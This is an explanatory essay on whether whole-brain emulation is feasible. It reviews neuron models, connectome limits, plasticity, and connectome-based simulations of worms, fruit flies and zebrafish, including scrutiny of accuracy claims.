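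Shores answers with what he calls an "argument for noise". He cites A. F. Murray's research, in which analogue noise helped artificial neural networks learn because errors led them to try new connection strengths. Shores concludes that an emulation needs analogue noise, with its infinite range of variations. But Murray's result supports only the weaker conclusion that learning benefits from noise. Computers can produce noise with steps far smaller than anything a synapse could register, and Shores gives no example of learning that depends on the difference between such noise and analogue noise.

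He also doubts that computers can produce the right kind of noise. Some irregularities in the brain resemble what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called wild randomness, in which extreme events are much more common than on a bell curve and each event affects later ones. Nobody can predict such a process, but programs can generate one with the same statistics, and an emulation only has to match the statistics. That would not be enough if the apparent noise carried information that matters, a possibility Sandberg and Bostrom call "hidden variables", but they know of no evidence for it.

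Shores has a better case about personal identity. He compares the brain to a slot machine. A good copy of a slot machine pays out with the same odds, but not on the same pulls. Chance events in a copied person's brain would likewise differ from those in the original, and the copy might grow into someone else. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to survive as an emulation, but the convergence argument requires only that the emulation have a capable mind.

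### Chaos

In a chaotic system, a small difference grows roughly exponentially. If the difference between a brain and its copy doubled every tenth of a second, making the copy's starting state a thousand times more accurate would delay the divergence by only one second. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis has made the related objection that no computer can reproduce consciousness because it arises from "unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells". Koene replied to Muehlhauser that Nicolelis had no evidence for this and that Nicolelis himself uses computational models of neurons.

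Unpredictable processes can still be computable. Weather models are nonlinear and chaotic and can't predict the weather on a particular day next year, but they produce realistic storms and seasons. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, an emulation likewise doesn't have to predict exactly what the original brain would do, as long as its error is smaller than the brain's own noise. The original brain would also have behaved differently if its noise had been different, and still worked.

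An emulation whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise can still drift away from the brain's behavior, because noise tends to average out and a consistent error doesn't. Suppose noise changes the effect of each learning event by about 1% in a random direction. Over 10,000 independent events, the average error falls to about 0.01%. If a model's learning rule is always 0.1% too strong, its error is a tenth of the noise in a single event but ten times the average noise over all 10,000. Whether this drift matters depends on how well the brain corrects itself. A faithful emulation has to keep its systematic errors small for as long as it is meant to run, which is much harder to check than its accuracy from one moment to the next.

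### Searle's room and the replacement of neurons

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the person answers by matching the symbols against the rules. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but neither the person nor the book understands Chinese.

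Searle considered a program that reproduces every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and adapted his Chinese room example to it. In this version, the person in the room opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes laid out like that brain, and still understands no Chinese. Many philosophers reply that the whole system understands, not the person inside it. Searle answered that the person could memorise all the rules and work outdoors, so that the person was the whole system, and would still understand no Chinese.

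Nobody has settled whether a simulated brain would understand anything, but the forecast doesn't depend on it. In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumes from the start that the program's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he isn't disputing what the program can do. He also remarked, correctly, that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, but a simulated calculation does give the right sum. The products of intelligence that matter for the forecast, such as proofs, plans and designs, are more like the sum, because they can be used even if a simulation produced them.

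Gradual replacement leads to the same conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace one neuron with a device that responds to any input with the same signals the neuron would have sent. The neighbouring neurons receive the signals they would have received anyway, so the person behaves as before. The surgeons then replace the remaining neurons one by one, and if every device matches its neuron perfectly, the person's behaviour never changes.

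Shores retells a version by Moravec in which a robot surgeon works through the brain layer by layer. A computer temporarily takes over each layer, and the surgeon removes the tissue only after the patient confirms that she feels no change. Her report is behaviour, so if the computer matches her neurons, she will say she feels no change whether or not she is still conscious. Some people take the story to show that consciousness would survive, since it is hard to see at which neuron it would disappear. Others think it might fade without anyone noticing. Both groups can agree about what the patient would do, and the convergence argument depends only on that.

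The thought experiment assumes that each device matches its neuron in every signal that affects the rest of the brain, including chemical signals, and keeps matching it as the neuron changes with experience. Such devices would be difficult to engineer.

### Where detail might stop mattering

A system has scale separation when its small and large features differ so much in size or speed that the large ones can be described by their own rules. A laser's light comes from countless atoms, but physicists can predict its overall behaviour with equations that leave out the individual atoms. Turbulent fluids have no such gap, so small eddies keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like turbulence at every level.

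An experiment by Houweling and Brecht (2008) provides some evidence that small scales matter, since stimulating individual neurons could influence an animal's decisions about what it sensed. Modellers therefore can't always average over groups of neurons, but the experiment doesn't show whether they can ignore the chemistry within each neuron. Two simplifications look promising below the level of the neuron. Modellers might replace a synapse's detailed chemistry with a simple rule for how it responds, or they might track concentrations instead of individual molecules. The second option is doubtful in the tiny spines on which many synapses sit, because they contain so few molecules of some kinds that chance events can determine what happens.

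The 2007 workshop poll, an informal survey of people interested in emulation, favoured a level of detail between spiking networks and cell chemistry. But two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might have to include the states and positions of protein complexes. The poll mainly shows how much even sympathetic experts disagreed.

### From point neurons to branching ones

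The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that produces spikes. It treats the cell membrane as a capacitor that stores charge, with a resistor through which charge leaks away. The voltage u follows

τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R·I(t)

where u₀ is the resting voltage, I(t) the incoming current, R the resistance, and τ the time over which the voltage decays. When u reaches a threshold θ, the model records a spike and sets u back to a reset value.

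A model neuron might have a resting and reset voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −50, and a τ of 20 milliseconds. A steady current with R·I = 25 millivolts would eventually bring the voltage to −45, which is above the threshold, so the neuron fires after 20 × ln(25/5) ≈ 32 milliseconds. It then resets and repeats, firing about 31 times a second. With R·I = 19 millivolts it never fires. The model captures how a neuron adds up its inputs and how the effect of old inputs fades. But the modeller has to add a rule by hand to produce spikes, and the model can't produce the bursts of spikes seen in many real cells. A model by Eugene Izhikevich adds a second variable for recovery and can produce bursts and many other firing patterns, though neither variable corresponds to a particular part of the cell.

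Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a more physical model in 1952, based on experiments with the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Their equation follows the currents that flow through different channels in the membrane:

C dV/dt = I − gₙₐm³h(V − Eₙₐ) − gₖn⁴(V − Eₖ) − gₗ(V − Eₗ)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, V its voltage, and I the incoming current. The three terms after I are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each g is the maximum conductance of its channels, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. They change at rates that depend on the voltage. A rise in V opens the sodium gates quickly, sodium flows in and raises V further, and then the sodium gates close while the slower potassium gates open and bring V back down. The equations therefore produce the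 spike without a separate rule for it. Modellers can also simulate a drug that blocks one type of channel. However, the equations require more computation and more measured values than simpler models do.

Both models still treat the neuron as a single point. A compartment model divides its branches into sections, each with its own voltage and channels, and lets current flow between neighbours. For section i this adds the term

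Σ gᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ)

over all adjoining sections j. Such a model can include local spikes that start in one dendrite, and spikes that travel backwards from the cell body. It can also make the effect of two inputs depend on whether they arrive on the same branch. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that detailed models may have thousands of compartments, but that two to five may be enough in many situations. According to a review that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, models with few compartments can handle most known computations, with the possible exception of some nonlinear processing in dendrites.

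David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested that exception in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They trained artificial neural networks to predict the millisecond-by-millisecond output of a detailed compartment model of a large pyramidal neuron, from the fifth layer of the cortex, given the model's inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers to match it well. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the model, one hidden layer was enough. These receptors open only if a chemical signal arrives while the local voltage is already raised, so their effects depend on where and when inputs arrive on the neuron's branches. Most of the difficulty therefore came from this one kind of receptor.

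This is good evidence that a point neuron is a poor substitute for this kind of cell if the timing of every spike matters. It does not show that one neuron is as intelligent as a deep network, or that an emulation would need a deep network for every neuron. The number of layers measures how hard it was for one kind of artificial network to imitate the cell, and the original equations describe the cell more directly. The imitated cell was itself a model, so the experiment can't reveal anything about real neurons that the model leaves out. The experiment also did not test whether the brain as a whole needs such precision. A circuit might tolerate many mistimed spikes, or its learning might depend on their exact timing.

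Even with better equations, a model neuron needs suitable values for its channel strengths. Sandberg and Bostrom report that different combinations of these values can produce the same activity, so modellers may not need to find the one true combination. But the combinations that work lie in narrow, separate regions, so setting each value roughly right may produce a neuron that doesn't work.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

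A connectome lists contacts between neurons, but the effect of a contact depends on molecules that electron microscopes mostly can't identify. The same transmitter may excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on the receiving cell's receptors. Some synapses are silent because they lack AMPA receptors, which carry much of the fast signal between neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom note that these synapses look the same as working ones in electron micrographs. Structure does give some clues to a synapse's strength. The 2025 report describes work by Holler and colleagues (2021), who recorded from connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same synapses and found that larger ones were reliably stronger. If this holds for other types of synapse, researchers could estimate many strengths from images, but they would have to establish the relationship for each type.

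**Gap junctions** are channels that connect two cells directly, so current passes between them without a chemical transmitter. The two membranes are only about 2 nanometres apart at the junction, so a scan at 10-nanometre resolution, which the 2025 report uses to estimate the data from a human brain, would not resolve the gap. Sandberg and Bostrom describe these junctions as relatively rare in mammals, although they occur in places such as the retina.

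Neuromodulators are a bigger problem because they don't follow the wiring. In one simulation, dopamine from a single release could be detected 20 micrometres away, far beyond the synapse it came from. Nitric oxide, a gas, can spread through membranes for a tenth of a millimetre or more. Neuropeptides have no dedicated mechanism to clear them away, so their effects can last much longer than those of ordinary transmitters. In 2008 researchers knew of more than 200 neuromodulators, and Sandberg and Bostrom cited an estimate that about 50 more transmitters remained to be found.

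Waves of calcium spread through networks of glia, the cells that support neurons, and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. If an emulation has to include these effects in detail, Sandberg and Bostrom expect it to need at least ten times as much storage. The computing load would grow much less, because the waves take seconds rather than milliseconds.

Sandberg and Bostrom rated how likely each complication was to matter and how hard it would be to include. They rated unknown neuromodulators and ion channels "very likely" to be needed but only a "minor" difficulty, and everything they considered a "profound" difficulty "very unlikely" to be needed. Koene told Muehlhauser that he agreed with most of these ratings. The pattern is suspiciously convenient, and the "minor" rating for neuromodulators conflicts with their own text, which calls building quantitative models of neuromodulation "a sizeable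 challenge". The rating is fair for the extra computation but understates the laboratory work.

Researchers would have to do some of that work only once. If all cells of one type have the same receptors and respond to dopamine in the same way, researchers can measure a sample and apply the results to every cell of that type in a scan. Copying a particular person would also require measuring whatever differs between individuals. A species-generic emulation could use typical values, provided they work together.

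### Plasticity from milliseconds to months

The brain also changes as it runs, at very different speeds.

| Timescale | What changes | How modellers represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and channel gates | The neuron equations above |
| Tens of milliseconds to seconds | Temporary strengthening or weakening of a synapse after repeated use | One to three extra variables per synapse |
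| Minutes to hours | Lasting changes in synaptic strength, and the activity of genes that support them | Learning rules, or models of the chemistry |
| Hours to days | Appearance, loss and reshaping of some spines | Models of growth and geometry |
| Weeks to months | Growth and retraction of branches, and new neurons in a few regions | Models of growth and geometry |

Short-term changes in a synapse's strength are fairly easy to model. In Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram's model, a synapse has a limited supply of transmitter. Each spike uses some of it, and the supply recovers when the synapse rests. If each spike releases 40% of what is left, three spikes in quick succession release 40, 24 and about 14 units out of an initial 100. The synapse therefore responds more strongly to a new signal than to a continuing one.

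Longer-lasting changes often depend on the order of spikes. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse tends to grow stronger, and if it fires shortly afterwards, weaker. A common rule for the change in strength w, where Δt is the time from the sender's spike to the receiver's, is

Δw = A·exp(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0, and Δw = −B·exp(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

A and B set the size of the change, and τ is typically some tens of milliseconds. An event measured in milliseconds can alter a synapse for hours. But according to the 2025 report, such simple rules don't capture the effects of firing rate and of bursts. Researchers have identified about 200 chemical species that take part in synaptic plasticity. Many may be backups for a few core functions, in which case a handful of variables per synapse would be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this likely for most of the observed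 effects, but did not know whether a model would also need the full chain of reactions or the activity of genes.

These slower processes are hard to study because the most detailed images require dead tissue. Such an image shows a synapse's fine structure once, but researchers need to know how it changes over hours or days in a living animal. Simulation errors also accumulate more seriously in these processes, because an error in a learning rule affects how the brain develops, while an error in a neuron's voltage may disappear after the next spike.

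Modellers could avoid the problem by fixing all the synapses at their scanned strengths. Such a model might still behave sensibly for a while. Perception, speech and old knowledge would rely on connections that the scan had captured. Working memory, which holds a telephone number while one dials it, may depend on continuing activity in the prefrontal cortex rather than on new synaptic changes. But the model would forget a conversation once that activity ended. Sandberg and Bostrom compare the result to "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", the inability to form new long-term memories.

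A brain model with fixed synapses would be more impaired than patients with amnesia. Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus on both sides in an operation in 1953, could hold a conversation but soon forgot it. Other parts of his brain could still learn, so he got better over several days at tracing a shape seen in a mirror, although he did not remember practising. A model with fixed synapses could not acquire even a skill like this.

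A fixed copy of an expert could still be useful for short tasks, if its operators restarted it from the same state each time and gave it written notes. Today's language models work in a similar way, with fixed weights and a record of the conversation so far. But a person relies on learning during any project that takes weeks, and the notes would have to replace all of that learning.

### Do memories survive in structure alone?

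Emulation from a dead brain also assumes that long-term memories are stored in something a scan can find. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including both experts on memory traces and others from the wider field. Of these, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories are maintained mainly by patterns of connections and the strengths of synapses. That view fits the general picture behind emulation, but there was no clear consensus about which specific features matter or at what scale, so a scanning team would have no agreed list of what to record.

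There is better evidence that memories do not require continuous activity. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* reports that long-term memory and personality survive without major harm. Some avalanche victims have survived a cold-induced cardiac arrest with their memories intact. In one experiment, worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after being frozen and revived. However, *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by one of the experimenters, cautions that nobody has independently replicated the result and that a worm's nervous system is far smaller than a human's. The most recent memories are probably more easily lost. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulated person to forget the time just before the scan, because some information exists only as activity or short-lived chemical states.

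These cases show that the brain can stop and restart. They don't show that a connectome holds the memories, because a cooled patient keeps every receptor and protein in place, including those a microscope would miss. Those molecules might be predictable from the visible structure, or they might hold part of the memory themselves.

The convergence argument depends more on reproducing the brain's plasticity than on preserving one person's memories. An emulation that lacked those memories but could still learn might be taught again, as a child is. If it had neither memories nor the ability to learn, it would have no way to become intelligent.

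## What worms, flies and fish show about wiring and behaviour

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of a human brain, so researchers use small animals to test whether a connectome is enough to predict what a nervous system does. They build a model from the connectome and compare its output with measurements from living animals. A match is weak evidence if the modellers adjusted the model until it agreed with those same measurements. The value of a result depends on which numbers in the model came from the animal's anatomy and which the modellers fitted or assumed.

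### The worm since 1986

The connectome of the worm *C. elegans* was mapped before any other animal's, but the original map was incomplete. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), it left a major gap in the wiring of the ventral nerve cord. Earlier attempts to fill the gap assumed, without justification, that a few mapped neurons were typical of others.

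OpenWorm, an international open-science project, set out to show how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes modular software in which researchers can replace one part of the worm without rebuilding the rest. A later overview, also titled *OpenWorm* (2018), explains how the project joined c302, a framework for modelling the neurons, to Sibernetic, a simulation of the worm's soft body in fluid or gel. The project has produced useful tools, but not a simulated worm whose neurons generate the animal's normal range of behaviour.

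A group at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published BAAIWorm in 2024. It models 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, each with a realistic shape and divided into compartments, and a body with 96 muscles in a simulated three-dimensional environment. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does.

The contacts between BAAIWorm's neurons came from the connectome, and the electrical properties of a few representative neurons came from laboratory recordings. But the modellers adjusted the connection strengths until the correlations between neurons resembled those recorded in live worms. They also fitted the step that turns motor neuron activity into muscle contractions. The match with recorded correlations therefore results from the fitting, and the zigzag path depends partly on the fitted link to the muscles. *From small brains to smart machines* (2026), a review,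 suggests that a model combining brain, body and environment could replace some slow experiments on live worms. To do that, the model would have to predict results that its builders had not already used.

After forty years, nobody has faithfully emulated even this small nervous system, which seems to count against the convergence argument. This may be partly due to a lack of effort, since the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. But more effort would not help if the wiring diagram lacked information that a model needs.

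### Measuring one neuron's influence on another

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested this directly. They bred worms in which a pulse of light could excite a single chosen neuron while a fluorescent protein showed the activity of the others. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched which others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these (6%), the unstimulated neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

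A signal can reach a neuron through many intermediate cells, so comparing these responses with a list of direct contacts would not have been a fair test of the connectome. The researchers therefore built a model that included every route. They took the connection strengths from the connectome, estimated from gene expression whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and used common assumptions about timing.

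Where the model predicted a large response, the measured response also tended to be larger. But across all pairs, its predictions of response size had an R² below zero, which means they were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

A connectome shows neither the true strength of a connection nor its sign, which could explain the mismatch. The researchers therefore fitted both to their own measurements, without adding any connections missing from the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but remained poor, even with the measurements used for fitting.

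They then studied 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts the release of neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators. The wiring matched these worms' responses better than those of normal worms, though still not well. In 53 pairs of neurons, normal worms showed a response that the mutants lacked, which suggests that the signal travelled entirely outside the synapses. The neuron RID, for example, strongly affected three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection. Some of these signals took less than a second, so modellers can't treat them all as slow changes in the worm's overall state.

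The experiment has limits. The worms were immobilised, and their genetic modifications made them sluggish: they averaged 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, against 0.15 for normal worms. Some of the disagreement may come from wrong assumptions about timing. Randi and colleagues also point out that diffusing neuropeptides may suit a tiny animal particularly well, since a larger brain could limit their speed and reach. The worm may therefore be a harder case for wiring-based models than a mouse, despite having far fewer neurons.

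The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the connectome did. Modellers have begun to check their models against such measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates the neurons that control forward and backward movement, excites them one at a time, and compares the results with a map from real stimulation experiments.

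### A fly brain with one fitted number

The fruit fly gives more encouraging results. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons as leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons, with a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45 and a τ of 20 milliseconds. In the usual equation for such neurons, g, the combined input from other neurons, takes the place of R·I(t). It fades over τₛ = 5 milliseconds:

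τₛ dg/dt = −g

When a neuron fires, g in each receiving neuron jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them if the sender is excitatory, and drops by the same amount if the sender is inhibitory.

A single spike arriving through 100 synapses adds 27.5 millivolts to g. Because g decays faster than the voltage can respond, the voltage peaks only about 4.3 millivolts above rest, less than the 7 millivolts needed for the neuron to fire. Two such spikes arriving together would raise the voltage by about 8.7 millivolts, enough to make the neuron fire.

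The synapse counts came from the connectome, and machine learning predicted each neuron's transmitter from electron-microscope images. Most other values came from earlier experiments and models. The researchers fitted only the 0.275-millivolt value, choosing it so that exciting the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), at about 80% of its maximum rate.

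The model has only one fitted number, but it makes several simplifying assumptions. It treats all neurons as electrically identical and silent until stimulated. It leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides and the shapes of neurons, and it assumes that glutamate always inhibits, although in flies it can also excite. When the researchers made glutamate excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

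The wiring still matters a great deal. With the true connectome, simulated sugar activated MN9 in every run. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs.

The model also made correct predictions that were not obvious from the wiring. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron involved in grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. It also predicted that a little-understood class of taste neurons would suppress feeding, although earlier work had linked them to attraction, and stimulating them in living flies did suppress feeding. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a separate study of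 antennal grooming, in which Özdil and her colleagues also found a link between predictions from the connectome and the behaviour of real flies.

Most of the model's failures involve features of the brain that it leaves out. It wrongly predicted that exciting an inhibitory cell type called Phantom would not make the fly extend its proboscis. Phantom may work by suppressing another inhibitory neuron, which the model can't reproduce because all its neurons are silent at rest. The model also failed to predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea. When the researchers disrupted neuropeptide processing in Usnea, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced, so Usnea probably relies on signals that the model lacks.

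### What the 95% measures

News reports often say this model is 95% accurate, as Futurism did when describing its predictions of the fly's motor behaviour. The figure most likely comes from an experiment in which Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 cell types in the feeding region of living flies, one type at a time. They recorded whether the fly extended the base of its proboscis and compared the results with the model's predictions.

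| | Fly extended it | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were right for 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. Always predicting "no extension" would have scored 87%, because 92 of the types had no effect in real flies. The model's more impressive result was identifying 10 of the 14 cell types that do cause extension, with only one false alarm.

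Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91% were correct, or 84% without the experiment in the table. These are good results for such a simple model, but they concern two well-studied circuits, and most of the predictions were about whether a neuron has some effect. They do not show that the model reproduces 95% of a fly's behaviour or brain activity. The researchers warn that its firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

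### Fitting a fly's vision to a task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, relied more on fitting. Their model covers 64 cell types in the pathway flies use to see motion. The connectome determined which cells connect and through how many synapses. They fitted 734 other values, including each cell type's response speed and the strength per synapse between each pair of connected types, by training the network on short films until it could detect motion.

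The training used no recordings of neurons. The researchers repeated it to produce 50 models, then compared the models' activity with the findings of 26 earlier studies of living flies. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* (2025), the two agreed almost entirely. The models correctly picked out the T4 and T5 cells, which are known to detect motion, and suggested that some other cells might too.

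This is strong evidence that wiring combined with the right task can reveal what neurons do. However, the modellers had to know what the circuit was for. Motion detection was a safe choice for this part of the fly's brain, but nobody could write a similar training task for most of the human cortex. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that the method is more likely to work where each neuron connects to relatively few others, as in real brains.

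In a March 2025 preprint, Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin found that connectome-based models have limits even within the fly visual system. The Transmitter reports that the models predicted fairly well whether a cell preferred light or dark spots. But many of them assumed that larger neurons respond to a larger part of the visual field, which was not true in the flies. Cell types with similar connections also did not always respond to similar things. Clandinin compared such models to a pointillist painting, which gives a good overall picture even though each dot means little by itself.

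### The embodied fly

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes combining existing models, including the 2024 brain model, whose lead author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon.

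In each cycle, simulated taste or dust excites sensory neurons in the brain model. The program calculates the brain's response, reads the activity of a few descending neurons (which carry signals from the brain towards the body) and converts that activity into commands. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, and new sensory signals go back to the brain. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing physics simulation with 87 joints.

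| In the video | From the connectome model | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | one neuron type's activity, read as forward speed | gait and leg coordination |
| Turning | two neuron types' activity, read as steering | the leg movements |
| Grooming | signal from antennal touch neurons to grooming neurons | the foreleg movements |
| Feeding | signal from taste neurons to MN9 | the physical proboscis |
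| Visual activity | almost no effect on behaviour | the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues |

Controllers trained to imitate real flies produced the detailed leg movements. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord do this, and Eon Systems' model included none of them. The team also chose by hand how strongly a given neuron's activity would affect, for example, turning speed. Eon acknowledges all this and says the result does not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full behaviour.

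*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) argues that a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. The 2024 shuffling experiment suggests that the wiring contributed something, since a randomly rewired brain would probably have failed to trigger feeding. But the 2024 study had already shown this without a body. To show that the body added evidence, Eon could have run the same body with a shuffled connectome and with a simple script, and compared the results with real flies' movements.

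Independent scientists were unconvinced. In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), an article in The Verge, the neuroscientist Shahab Bakhtiari said that the technical account was still not enough to validate the company's claims. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted comparisons with real behaviour on clearly defined measures. He also noted that nobody had explained Andregg's figure of "91% behavior accuracy". That figure matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 study, which did not test the embodied fly. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University objected that the system lacked neurotransmitters and connection strengths. In fact, the model includes predicted transmitters and uses synapse counts as strengths, but it has no direct measurements of either for most connections.

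Another critic, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, was less independent. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes him as saying he had advised Eon privately and warned against claiming an upload without very good evidence.

Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. By that standard, the 2024 model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes the stricter test of comparing activity in the model with that in a living fly. Flies have a ring of neurons in which a moving patch of activity tracks the direction the fly is facing. A faithful emulation should reproduce the patch's movement as the virtual fly turns. It should also reproduce the changes in behaviour caused by hunger and other internal states.

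### Lifelike movement without a connectome

A simulated fly can move realistically without a copy of a fly's brain. In 2025, Roman Vaxenburg, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues published a physical simulation of a fly's body controlled by an ordinary artificial neural network. The network learned to make the body walk and fly in response to simple steering commands. It learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good ones. The network's connections were not modelled on those in a fly's brain. Its movements were realistic because the researchers rewarded it for moving like real flies.

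Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence of emulation, particularly when the body's controllers were trained on that movement. Turaga told The Transmitter that a connectome of the brain and nerve cord might one day replace those controllers in guiding the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes a connectome that now covers both, in which groups of connected neurons correspond to behaviours such as walking, feeding and escape.

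By September 2026, researchers had also released a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,700 fully checked neurons. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports that programmers soon connected versions of it to video games and trading bots. The Minecraft version has 176,422 simple neurons and a wiring file of only 46.6 megabytes. These projects show how easily people can copy a connectome once it exists. They provide little evidence of the copies' accuracy, because a fly has no natural response to a video game to compare with the model's behaviour.

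### Forecasting a fish's brain

The larval zebrafish is transparent, so a microscope can record most of its brain while it is alive. Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues at Google Research, Harvard and the Janelia Research Campus built ZAPBench, a benchmark they published in 2025, from such a recording. The recording covers more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours, at roughly one image of the brain per second, while the fish responds to visual scenes. Forecasting models receive a short stretch of activity and must predict the next 32 images, or about half a minute. The researchers kept one type of scene out of the training data to test the models on something new.

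The first models beat simple rules such as predicting each neuron's average activity, but their predictions could still improve a lot. All their parameters came from fitting past activity, so even a perfect score would show only a good simulation, not an emulation. Such a model might still fail if someone silenced a group of neurons.

ZAPBench may become a better test of wiring than anything available for the fly, because researchers are also mapping the connectome of the same individual fish. Modellers will be able to forecast its neural activity with and without the wiring and measure how much the wiring helps. In flies, they have usually had to compare wiring from one animal with activity from others.

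A smaller fish study has already combined the two kinds of data. In 2024, Ashwin Vishwanathan, Sebastian Seung and colleagues built a network from a partial wiring diagram of a larval zebrafish's brainstem. The network predicted how neurons there represent eye position, and its predictions agreed statistically with recordings from living fish. As with fly vision, the researchers already knew a good deal about what the circuit does.

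### Many models can fit the same brain

Even with a perfect connectome and good recordings, modellers may find several models that fit the data equally well but differ in their other predictions. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Suppose neurons A and B each have ten synapses onto neuron C and always fire together in the recordings. When they do, C's voltage rises by 5 millivolts. A might contribute all 5 and B nothing, or A might contribute 10 and B subtract 5. The wiring is the same either way, and longer recordings won't show which is right as long as A and B keep firing together. An experimenter could distinguish the two models by exciting A alone, since the first predicts a rise of 5 millivolts and the second a rise of 10.

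*Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) argues that realistic networks of spiking neurons always have this problem, even when modellers include the best available wiring data. The 2024 fly model has a mild form of it. When Shiu and colleagues lowered or raised their one fitted number by 30% and adjusted the sensory input where necessary, accuracy fell only from 91% to 85% or 88%. This stability is reassuring, but it also means that experiments of this kind can't determine the number precisely.

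Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how much recording it would take to solve the problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They created an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for a brain and a "student" network as a model of it. Both had the same connections with the same strengths, but they hid other properties of the teacher's neurons from the student, such as how strongly each neuron responds to its input. They then trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity.

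A student network with the same wiring as the teacher, but trained only to match its overall output, often had quite different activity inside. When the student was also trained to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the unrecorded neurons tended to match too. The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended mainly on how many independent patterns the activity contained, and much less on the size of the network. If 1,000 neurons mostly vary in 20 shared patterns, the number required would be closer to 20 than to 1,000. Without the shared wiring, matching the recorded neurons did not make the others match.

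Emulation may therefore not require recording every neuron in a large brain, provided that the connectome gives the correct connection strengths and the equations include every signal that matters. At least the second condition fails in the worm. Randi and colleagues let the strengths and signs vary freely and still found no setting that fitted the data well. More recordings can help choose between models that all fit, but if none fits, modellers need to add what is missing, such as neuropeptides.

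Perturbation experiments help with both problems. If two neurons are active together, one may drive the other, or a third, unrecorded neuron may drive both. When an experimenter excites one of them at random times, the third neuron can't account for the other's responses at those times. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) proposes using such experiments to build an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others, and using the connectome to decide where to look. Its analysis also suggests that the fly's brain activity is best described by small, largely independent circuits, which researchers could study separately.

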